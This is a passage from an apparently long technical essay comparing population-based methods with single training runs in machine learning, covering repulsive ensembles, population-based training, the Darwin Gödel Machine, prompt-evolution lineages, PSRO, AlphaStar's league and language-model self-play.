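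Nostalgebraist's prediction is therefore right for a population that starts from random weights. A small cluster of networks later in training would mostly stay in one basin. Pretrained networks are far more stable than random ones, but not always stable enough to stay in the same basin. Kwok and colleagues found that more pretraining sometimes made language models easier to separate during fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues' BERT models started from the same pretrained weights and still ended up in separate basins.

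Networks can still learn different functions without a barrier between them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues branched small language models at various points in training and compared their disagreement with that of fully separate runs. Their fitted rule is

share of disagreement lost = 0.857 × (share of training in common)^0.445

| Training in common | Disagreement kept |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 83% |
| 12.5% | 66% |
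| 50% | 37% |
| 90% | 18% |

The last row extrapolates beyond the branching points they tested. The decline is gradual, with no single moment after which all copies become alike.

Population splits don't affect the first model in Sourbut's analogy, which has only one or two organisms. Even if a population splits, each branch can still move down its own gradient on average, so Sourbut is right about individual steps.

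The second model is more vulnerable because it assumes that genes eventually mix throughout the population and that mutations don't change one another's effects. If a half-and-half blend of two good networks is useless, the effect of one weight must depend heavily on the others. Such networks resemble species whose hybrids don't survive, and the average of their weights describes neither network. Splitting matters for the comparison over a whole training run because a population can keep several solutions, while a single run ends with one.

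An evolving population might not stay split into different types unless rare types have an advantage, but a deep ensemble keeps all its branches because its members never compete and are never copied or removed.

### Making the members repel each other

One way to make the members interact is to push similar ones apart. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, add a repulsive term to each member's gradient step:

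change in w_i = step size × [−(slope of the loss at w_i) − (sum over j of the slope of k(w_i, w_j)) / (sum over j of k(w_i, w_j))]

Here w_i is member i's list of weights, and k = e^(−|w_i − w_j|²/h) measures how close members i and j are. The value of h sets the range of the repulsion. The gradient of k with respect to w_i points towards w_j, so subtracting it pushes w_i away from w_j.

Suppose two members have one weight each, the loss is w²/2 and h = 1. Ordinary gradient descent takes both weights to 0, but with repulsion they settle at 0.52 and −0.52, where the slope of the loss balances the repulsion. Each member therefore has a slightly higher loss than it would alone.

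Two networks with different weights can compute the same function, for instance if they differ only by swapping two neurons, so ensemble members can be far apart in weight space and still make the same predictions. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried pushing the members' outputs apart on a batch of data.

They argue for repulsion mainly as a way to measure uncertainty. They show that as the number of members grows without limit, the members spread out according to the Bayesian probability of each set of weights given the data. In their experiments, repulsive ensembles estimated uncertainty better and had competitive accuracy. Repulsion seems less useful for lowering the loss. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a related penalty for similarity between their language models, the models disagreed more but individually got worse, which largely cancelled the benefit.

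Repulsion pushes ensemble members out of crowded regions, much as bacteria benefit from eating what others don't. But the members only move, as neurons do under gradient flow. Each has exactly one successor, so none is copied or removed.

### Changing how much each member counts

Selection can enter through the weights of the average. Suppose model i counts for a share p_i, and L_i is the probability it gave to the correct answer on a new example. Bayesian model averaging updates the shares by

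new p_i = p_i × L_i / L̄

where L̄ is the sum of p_j L_j over all models. The change in p_i is p_i × (L_i − L̄)/L̄, which is the replicator equation in discrete steps, with L_i as the fitness. It is the same calculation as the one for the butler's guilt.

For example, suppose three models start with equal shares and always assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 to the correct answer. After 10 examples, their shares are 84.8%, 13.7% and 1.5%. After 30, the best model has 99.6%. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call this "soft model selection", since it searches for the single best model, while an ordinary ensemble combines models.

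This kind of selection can remove the benefit of the ensemble. If three classifiers with independent errors are right 80%, 80% and 81% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.9% of the time. If their probabilities are equally well calibrated, the third classifier will usually get nearly all the weight after enough examples, and accuracy will fall to about 81%.

To avoid this, a developer could score each model by how much increasing its share would improve the ensemble. A model that makes unusual mistakes would then score higher when its share was small, and several models could keep a share indefinitely, like the edge and colour neurons in the picture network.

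With either score, the update creates no new members. Giving a model more influence, even a 99.6% share, doesn't produce a second copy that could train further and become different.

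## What changes when successful runs are copied?

In population-based training (PBT), a successful model really does leave copies, and each copy trains further and becomes different. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it as a way to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers normally fix before training starts. One common version works like this:

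1. Start several runs in parallel, each with its own random weights and settings.
2. Train each run by gradient descent for a while.
3. Score every run on the measure the developer cares about, which can differ from the training loss.
4. Overwrite the weights and settings of each run in the bottom 20% with those of a random run from the top 20%.
5. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and go back to step 2.

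### Two workers and two weights

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate PBT with a model that has two weights, θ₀ and θ₁. The true score is 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), which is highest when both weights are zero. The workers can measure this score but can't calculate its gradient. They can only follow the gradient of a substitute,

1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²)

where h₀ and h₁ are settings. Both workers start at (0.9, 0.9), where the true score is −0.42. Worker A has h = (1, 0), so it changes only the first weight, and worker B has h = (0, 1), so it changes only the second. If they train separately, A ends at (0, 0.9) and B at (0.9, 0), and both score 0.39.

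Now suppose that after every four steps, the worse worker copies the better one's weights but keeps its own h. With a learning rate of 0.1, four steps multiply the weight a worker is training by 0.41. After the first four, A's weights are (0.37, 0.9) and B's are (0.9, 0.37). Their scores are tied, so let B copy A. Four steps later, B has reached (0.37, 0.37) and scores 0.93, while A scores 0.37 and copies B. The scores then approach the maximum of 1.2.

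In the paper's version, the copying worker also slightly alters its h. Jaderberg and colleagues found that copying produced most of the improvement and altering h only a little. But copying helps here only because the workers have different settings. If B had also copied A's h and left it unchanged, both workers would have trained the first weight and stopped at 0.39.

The winning weights were trained for four steps with h = (1, 0), then four with h = (0, 1), and so on. A single run with that schedule would have reached the same weights, so the second worker was useful only for finding the schedule.

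### What selection adds to the gradients

Population-based training (PBT) has variation, heredity and differential reproduction, with models as the organisms. A copied model keeps everything its parent has learned, unlike the offspring of the animals Pope described.

Nearly everything the weights learn still comes from gradients. In one experiment, 32 translation models each trained for 400,000 steps and compared themselves with another randomly chosen model every 2,000 steps. Each of these 6,400 comparisons ended in either copying or not copying, so selection supplied at most 6,400 bits. The models took 12.8 million gradient steps, each of which could adjust every weight. PBT randomly changes only the settings, so selection mainly tunes those, although it also spreads weights that have turned out well.

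Jaderberg and colleagues tested PBT on three sets of games. The comparison was random search, which trains the same number of models separately with random settings and keeps the best one. The scores are percentages of human performance:

| Games | Models trained | Random search | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab (15 levels) | 40 | 93 | 106 |
| Atari (4 games) | 80 | 147 | 181 |
| StarCraft II (6 mini-games) | 30 | 36 | 39 |

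For translation, PBT improved slightly on settings that experts had already tuned heavily. The test BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 22.30 to 22.65.

"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" also compares copying only the weights, only the settings, or both, with 20 models on four DeepMind Lab levels. Copying only the weights beat random search on two levels, copying only the settings beat it on one, and full PBT, which copies both, beat it on all four. A setting that works well late in training may be useless for a model at an early stage, which could explain why the two need to be copied together. PBT also did better than runs that used its final settings from start to finish, so changing the settings during training matters too.

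### Why quick gains win

PBT selects runs by their current scores, so it can eliminate runs that would have done better later. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) gives the learning rate as an example. The best schedules usually keep it high for much of training, but lowering it often improves the score immediately, so PBT tends to lower it too early.

Suppose two copies of a model each have a loss of 1.0, half from patterns they haven't learned and half from jitter caused by their large steps. One copy keeps its learning rate and removes 10% of the remaining unlearned part in each round. The other cuts its learning rate tenfold, which reduces the jitter to 0.05 but also slows its learning to 1% per round. After one round, their losses are 0.95 and 0.545, so PBT would replace the first copy with the second. But if the first copy had kept its learning rate for 30 rounds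 and then made the same cut, its loss after round 31 would have been 0.07, compared with 0.42 for the second.

Copying also reduces variety. No new lineages join the population, so the number of original ones can only fall. In the two experiments for which Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees, every final model descended from the same initial one, although some other lineages had lasted a long time. PBT gives models no advantage for being rare. With 10 models, PBT beat random search on only two of the four Atari games, but with 20 or more it did so on all four. Jaderberg and colleagues think that small populations lose their variety too soon and get stuck.

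The 2021 paper's remedy, FIRE PBT, accounts for how fast a run is improving. On ImageNet, it outperformed PBT and matched a hand-tuned learning-rate schedule. However, *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) did not compare against FIRE PBT because of difficulties reproducing it. That paper's method, MF-PBT, consistently beat PBT and random search on simulated control tasks at both training lengths tested, with 32 agents and seven seeds.

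### Keeping the losers

Another way to protect slow starters is to delete nothing. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit code, including their own. The language model's weights never change, so the population consists of programs.

In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few existing children. The parent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. A new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent.

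Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system:

| Which agent becomes the parent | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent in the archive | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always the best so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Always the latest that works | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The last row removes selection as well as the archive, because a new agent replaces the old one even when it is worse, as long as it can still edit code. This row can't isolate the archive's effect, though they present it as the test of whether the archive matters. The middle row is a fairer single-trajectory baseline, since it builds only on the best agent found. Building on the best agent instead of the latest closes about 60% of the gap to the full system on SWE-bench and two-thirds on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The remaining 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8.0 on Polyglot are the better estimate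 of what the other lineages contributed.

That estimate is rough because the Polyglot scores come from 50 tasks, so 8 points is four tasks. When Zhang and colleagues retested the best agent on the full benchmark, it scored only 30.7%, probably because some of its lead had been luck. But three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points. If the single-walker version varies as little, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

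The family tree from the SWE-bench run also appears to show valley crossing. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded both. One or both dips could be noise in the scores, but an archive also protects against noise, because it doesn't eliminate an agent for an unlucky score.

*Hyperagents* (2026) extended the DGM so that agents can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves. With an archive, the median score over five runs was 0.710 at predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and 0.372 at designing rewards for a simulated robot. When each agent replaced its predecessor instead, the medians were 0.0 and 0.116. Removing the archive again removed selection too. The score of 0.0 also exaggerates the difference in ability, because the initial agent scored 0.0 only because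 it wrote its answers in the wrong format.

### One lineage or many?

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, isolated the effect of inheritance in such a search. In 1,750 short runs, a language model revised a prompt or a program after seeing some of its failures. In one condition, the model always revised the original, which amounts to best-of-n selection among first attempts. In the other, it revised the best version so far, forming a single greedy lineage. Inheritance raised accuracy by an average of 0.238, on a scale from 0 to 1, across seven tasks. On three of the tasks, they also tried a stronger model as the reviser, which brought no clear gain.

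A task with messages from bank customers shows why inheritance helps so much. The prompt has to list 12 categories, but their names appear only in the feedback, which covers four failures at a time. A search that restarts from the original prompt gets feedback on the same four failures every round, and its best prompts named exactly 4 categories. In a lineage, a revision fixes some failures and keeps the fixes, so the next round's feedback covers new failures. Prompts from the lineage named 11.7 categories on average.

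Yang and Shi's single lineage initially scored 0.372, well below the 0.664 of GEPA, a system that keeps several prompts and chooses parents among them. This gap did not show that GEPA's population helped, because GEPA's reviser already had instructions to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt. In a follow-up, Yang and Shi added one similar sentence to the single lineage's instructions, and it scored 0.856 and used less than half as many tokens. On a translation task where the prompt already listed the possible answers, the two had scored about the same, and the added sentence lowered the single lineage's score from 0.653 to 0.592.

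Yang and Shi's prompt searches stopped after at most eight evaluations, which gives a lineage little time to get stuck. Longer searches give mixed results:

- *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) allowed 512 calls to a language model. In one comparison, dividing them among several lineages and giving promising ones more scored 0.87, while a greedy search scored 0.68.
- *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared elaborate evolutionary systems with two simple methods: sampling programs independently, and sampling new ones after showing the model some earlier successes. With equal budgets, at least one simple method matched or beat the evolutionary system in every setting.
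- *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) kept only one champion program and no archive, and claims ten new records for packing circles at a cost of $28. It did not test whether an archive would have helped.

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason for the disagreement. The study varied the number of separate starts and the number of revisions per start on five tasks. The best way to split a fixed budget between starts and revisions depended on the task, the search strategy and the size of the budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single start was the best with forty. An ablation at one budget therefore can't establish how much a population helps in general.

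### Combining two lineages

Developers can combine two lineages of language models by merging their weights. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) produces a child from two models that developers fine-tuned from the same base:

child = base + a × (parent 1 − base) + (1 − a) × (parent 2 − base)

where a is a randomly chosen proportion. The base cancels out, leaving a × parent 1 + (1 − a) × parent 2, so the child is a point on the straight line through its parents. Merging can therefore fail if the loss rises between the two models, as it did for some of the blends in the previous section.

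In *Model Merging* (2026), the parents had different skills. A genetic algorithm searched for ways to combine models trained on maths with models trained on Japanese, Romanian, German or Dutch. It scored each offspring on translated school maths problems, and an answer counted only if both the number and the language were right. One model could presumably learn both skills by training on both kinds of data. Merging avoids that training by reusing what two separate runs have learned, much as sex combines mutations from different lineages.

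### From programs to gradient training

The archive experiments don't directly apply to gradient training, because editing a program is much riskier than taking a gradient step. When the DGM always modified its latest working agent, only 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code. SGD also replaces its latest weights at every step without checking that the new ones are better. This usually works because the steps are small and reduce the loss on average. When a step goes badly wrong, a developer can return to a saved checkpoint, which provides some of the protection of an archive without a population.

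Reinforcement learning is closer to the DGM's situation. Jaderberg and colleagues saw sharp drops in reward even late in Atari training, and they suggest that PBT is well suited to correcting them. But they mainly compared PBT with separate runs that never copied one another, which tests the effect of copying but not whether several lineages have to coexist.

To test whether the benefit of population based training (PBT) comes from keeping many lineages, a developer could briefly train 20 copies of one checkpoint, each with different settings, then keep only the best copy and repeat. This would take as much computation as PBT with 20 models. If it did as well as PBT, the benefit would come from testing many settings instead.

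## What changes when models are trained against each other?

In population-based training, a run's score depends only on its own model, but when models play a game against one another, the score also depends on the opponents. A model that wins 90% of its games today may win only 40% next week with the same weights, because its opponents have improved.

While the opponent stays fixed, a model's win rate depends only on the model's weights, and training can increase it. When the opponent changes, the same weights can give a different win rate, so there is no fixed loss surface. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so a model that plays both sides has an average result of exactly zero whatever its weights are. *GameSmith* therefore treats each side in turn as the learner, holds the other side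 fixed, and calculates how the learner could have done better. This gives a direction for every training step, but the steps together may never improve the model.

### Rock, paper, scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always switches to the best answer to its own previous strategy will cycle forever. If it starts with rock, it moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. It seems to improve at each step because each strategy beats the one before it.

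The safest strategy is to play each move a third of the time, which no opponent can beat on average. A learner can approach this mixture by fictitious play, in which it keeps all its past strategies and finds the best answer to the whole pool. If the pool holds r rocks, p papers and s scissors, the total scores against it are

rock: s − p

paper: r − s

scissors: p − r

Starting from a single rock, the learner adds two papers, and then paper and scissors score equally well. If ties go to the move that beats the last one added, the learner next adds three scissors, three rocks, three papers and so on. After 102 strategies, the pool holds 34 rocks, 35 papers and 33 scissors.

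The newest strategy is still a single move that is easy to beat. Only the pool as a whole approaches the even mixture, so a player has to draw from the pool at random to use that mixture.

### Policy-space response oracles

Nobody can list every strategy for poker or a video game in this way. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that finds strategies as it goes, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). For two players, it works like this:

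1. Give each player a set with one strategy in it, such as moving at random.
2. Play the strategies against each other and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a probability for each strategy in each player's set.
4. For each player, train a new network by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other player's set with those probabilities. The opponents stay frozen.
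5. Add the new networks to the sets and go back to step 2.

Freezing the opponents turns step 4 into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a stable score. Step 3 leaves open how to assign probability to the opponents, and particular choices reproduce several older methods. Putting all the probability on the newest opponent gives the learner that cycles, and spreading it evenly over past strategies gives fictitious play.

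Another choice is an equilibrium, a pair of mixtures that neither player can improve on alone. With this rule, PSRO solves rock, paper, scissors in two rounds. It starts with rock and adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play only paper, so PSRO adds scissors. The equilibrium among all three is the even mixture, which no strategy can beat. But PSRO had to collect every strategy in the game, which would be infeasible in a large game that needed as much mixing.

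A network trained only against an equilibrium may do badly against strategies that the equilibrium never uses. Lanctot and colleagues therefore keep every strategy's probability above a small minimum. One of their rules for setting the probabilities is the replicator equation with this minimum added. Here, a strategy with a larger share appears more often as an opponent for the next network, which learns to beat it, but it doesn't leave more copies.

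The method also requires a lot of computation. With ten strategies per player, the table has 100 entries for two players and 10,000 for four. Each new network may have to relearn the basics of the game. To reduce the computation, Lanctot and colleagues developed a version that trains a fixed number of networks in parallel against slightly outdated copies of one another.

A simpler pool contains only past checkpoints of one agent. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) describes a method that draws a frozen opponent from such a pool at the start of each game. It picks the latest checkpoint with a set probability and otherwise picks an earlier one at random. Only one agent is still learning, and its opponents come from its own training trajectory.

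### AlphaStar's league

The best-known large pool is the league used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe the league in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. In the game, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. Many strategies form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

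Twelve agents trained at once for 44 days. All started from networks trained to imitate human players. From time to time, a frozen copy of an agent joined the league as a new "player", while the agent itself continued training or started again. By the end, the league had almost 900 players.

The agents had three different roles:

| Agents | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Reset to the imitation network? |
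|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents | 35% current main agents, 50% past players of all kinds, 15% past players they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | At regular intervals | Never |
| 3 main exploiters | Current main agents, with some games against older copies while they win less than 20% | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | Always |
| 6 league exploiters | Past players of all kinds | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | 25% of the time |

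Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Neither has to be a good all-round player, because their role is to give the main agents problems to solve.

Drawing past opponents evenly would waste games on players that an agent already beats almost every time. The league instead picks opponent B for agent A with a probability proportional to

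(1 − A's chance of beating B)^k

where a higher k puts more emphasis on difficult opponents. If k = 2 and A beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, it meets them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of its games. An exploiter's trick therefore keeps coming up until the main agents can deal with it, whereas an even draw from hundreds of players would make it too rare to matter.

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the league in a smaller setting, with one map and one of the game's three races. The first test added the exploiters in stages. It measured the main agents' Elo rating against a fixed set of opponents, and also how well the whole league did against other leagues when each used its best mixture of players:

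| League | Elo of main agents | Performance of whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters too | 1,824 | 62% |

A 284-point Elo lead means winning roughly three games out of four, so the exploiters made a large difference. But each exploiter is another network to train, and using the same computation on the main agents might have produced part of the gain.

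The second test used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. As a measure of forgetting, it recorded each agent's win rate against whichever of its past versions gave it the most trouble:

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, drawn evenly | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly difficult ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
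| Half current version, half difficult past ones | 1,540 | 71% |

An agent that played only against its current version was rated just 21 Elo points lower than one that also played against past versions. However, it typically lost more often than it won against at least one of its earlier versions. Playing against past versions therefore added little general strength but prevented forgetting. The exploiters, which followed separate trajectories, added much more strength.

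Human data mattered even more than the exploiters. Without it, the Elo rating was 149 instead of 1,540. The imitation network had learned from 971,000 recorded games, and agents also received rewards for following strategies from those games. Much of the league's variety therefore came from human players, and a single network could reproduce it.

The full league contained about 3 million cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. Nearly all included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. This gap is too large to be explained by the greater number of possible trios with exploiters. If a quarter of the players were main agents, cycles would make up 2.5% of the trios with an exploiter and 0.01% of the trios with only main agents. As Vinyals and colleagues note, newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the main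 agents' history looks like steady progress along a path.

The league helped find strong networks, but each one could then play without it. One main agent for each race played on the public servers, and all three ranked above 99.8% of human players. Those games were anonymous, so they don't show how an agent would do against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

### When is one trajectory enough?

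AlphaGo Zero learned Go without a league. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes its training as a loop in which the system plays against itself, searching possible moves to play better than its network could alone. The network then learns from these games, which improves the next round of searches. Its successor, AlphaZero, used a similar approach for chess, shogi and Go.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains when self-play works. A game is transitive if its strategies can be ranked so that each one beats all those below it. In an approximately transitive game, an agent that learns to beat its current self usually beats its past selves too, so self-play produces stronger and stronger agents. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, it is unclear which opponents an agent should become stronger against.

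Most real games have a transitive part, in which stronger strategies beat weaker ones, and a cyclic part, in which strategies of similar strength beat one another in circles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) separates the two by sorting strategies into clusters. The order of the clusters gives the transitive part, and the size of each cluster shows how many strategies can form cycles at that level of strength. *A-PSRO* (2023) reports that gradient-based methods often get stuck in the cyclic part.

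But a cyclic game doesn't necessarily require several models. One network can play rock, paper and scissors with a third of the probability each, just as one genotype can develop at random into different types. The difficulty is getting there. If the network trains against itself by natural gradient, its probabilities follow the replicator equation:

rate of change of p_rock = p_rock × (p_scissors − p_paper)

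and similarly for the other two moves. The three growth rates in the brackets add up to zero, so the product of the probabilities never changes. Starting from 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, the product is 0.024. The even mixture has a product of 0.037, so the network circles around it without ever reaching it. With steps of finite size, it slowly spirals outwards.

Averaging the probabilities over time solves this problem. Over a complete cycle, p_rock returns to its starting value, which is possible only if p_scissors and p_paper have the same average. The same holds for the other pairs, so all three averages are equal. Another solution is an entropy bonus, which favours rarer moves, so the product of the three probabilities keeps rising until the mixture is even. In other games, a constant bonus would usually make play somewhat too random. Neither solution requires past opponents.

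Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used similar ideas in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which players hunt for each other's base on a partly hidden map. Their network trained only against its current self, with an entropy bonus and no human games. For play, they used a running average of the network's weights, which was consistently better than using the latest weights, although averaging weights isn't the same as averaging strategies.

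After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent ranked first on the public ladder in all ten weeks of a two-month trial and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier agent from two members of the same group had learned from expert games and trained against a population, but reached only the top 25. The new agent also had a much faster simulator, so the comparison doesn't show that dropping the population helped. Still, the new agent's results show that a single trajectory can reach superhuman play in a game with hidden information and many possible strategies.

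Straka and colleagues cite similar results elsewhere. One regularised learner reached superhuman play in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. On standard test games, a carefully tuned gradient method matched or beat PSRO. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, is an intermediate case because it trained against both its current self and past versions. Generals.io is far simpler than StarCraft II, so AlphaStar may still have needed its league. But cycles in a game aren't enough to show that a league is necessary.

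### Language models that play themselves

Recent self-play with language models mostly uses a single model. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a negotiation game. The same weights played both sides, and the prompt specified which side the model was on. *SPIRAL* kept no pool of past models.

The aim was to improve general reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tests, mostly in maths and science, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% after 400 training steps. Fine-tuning the same model on 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average to only 39.7%.

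Liu and colleagues also trained against fixed opponents. The model's win rate against a small version of Google's Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. They think it learned to exploit its opponent's habits. With self-play, the model always won 50% to 53% of its games against its version from 16 steps earlier. They take this as a sign of continued learning, but a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against its recent self. The reasoning scores are better evidence, but they don't show whether a pool would have worked better still, because the comparison was with fixed opponents.

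Cycling may also matter less here than in StarCraft. If the games are only practice for reasoning, a model could keep returning to old strategies and still benefit from having to deal with each new strategy it faces.

*GameSmith* extends this line of work by adding games instead of opponents. A language model writes new games, and automatic tests reject the faulty ones. This added 26 games to SPIRAL's three, with 336 variants in all. The training model still plays only against its current self. On 13 tests, a 4-billion-weight model improved from 45.5% to 62.5% by imitating a larger model's play and then to 64.9% through self-play, so most of the gain came from imitation. Li and colleagues report that the benefit for reasoning grew with the number of types of game, so varied tasks may provide some of the benefit that varied opponents provided in AlphaStar.

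In other methods, the two sides have different roles. The model in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) both writes questions and answers them, and each update uses the sum of the two losses. R-Zero, which *SPADE* (2026) describes in a survey of such methods, trains two copies of a model separately, one to write problems and the other to solve them. This worked better than using one model for both roles, but progress stopped after a few rounds. R-Zero's models affect each other's scores, but neither can take over the other's role, so they are closer to a pair of partners than to a population in which one model's share can grow at another's expense.

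### Opponents and ancestors

An agent can win games without passing its weights on to other agents. When a main exploiter in AlphaStar's league beat all the main agents, a frozen copy of it joined the league as a player, and the exploiter itself was reset to the imitation network. The main agents learned from losing to it, but no agent inherited its weights.

Main agents added copies of themselves to the league at regular intervals, whether or not they had been winning. Each continued from its own latest weights, so the league contained several separate trajectories that affected one another through their games. None replaced another, unlike the runs in population-based training. But the two kinds of competition can occur together. Vinyals and colleagues mention that the agents that reached human level in the team game Capture the Flag competed with each other under population-based training,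 so their game results could also affect which of them were copied.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) evolves programs by having them compete against their predecessors. The programs play Core War, a game in which each tries to crash the others inside a simulated computer. In each round, a language model writes and edits candidate programs, and the one that does best against all the earlier champions becomes the next champion. The language model's weights never change.

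The earlier champions form a pool of opponents, but they are frozen, so only the newest program adapts. As the pool grows, each new champion makes up a smaller part of it, so the target changes more slowly. Facing all the earlier champions instead of only the latest one reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

Even programs that had faced only the latest champion became better, over many rounds, at beating human-written programs they had never faced. But Kumar and colleagues still started every round in these runs with copies of all the earlier champions, which the language model could then edit. Since the shorter pool of opponents left these ancestors available, the extra cycles must have come from removing the old opponents.

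Within each round, the search also keeps an archive of candidate programs, grouped by how many processes they launch and how much memory they use. It saves the best program in each group, even if programs in other groups are stronger. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the single best program, the method became a greedy search that built on one program at a time, and its results were significantly worse, especially in later rounds. The language model, opponents and scoring rule were the same, so this is a fairly direct test of what coexisting candidates contribute, though only in one game.
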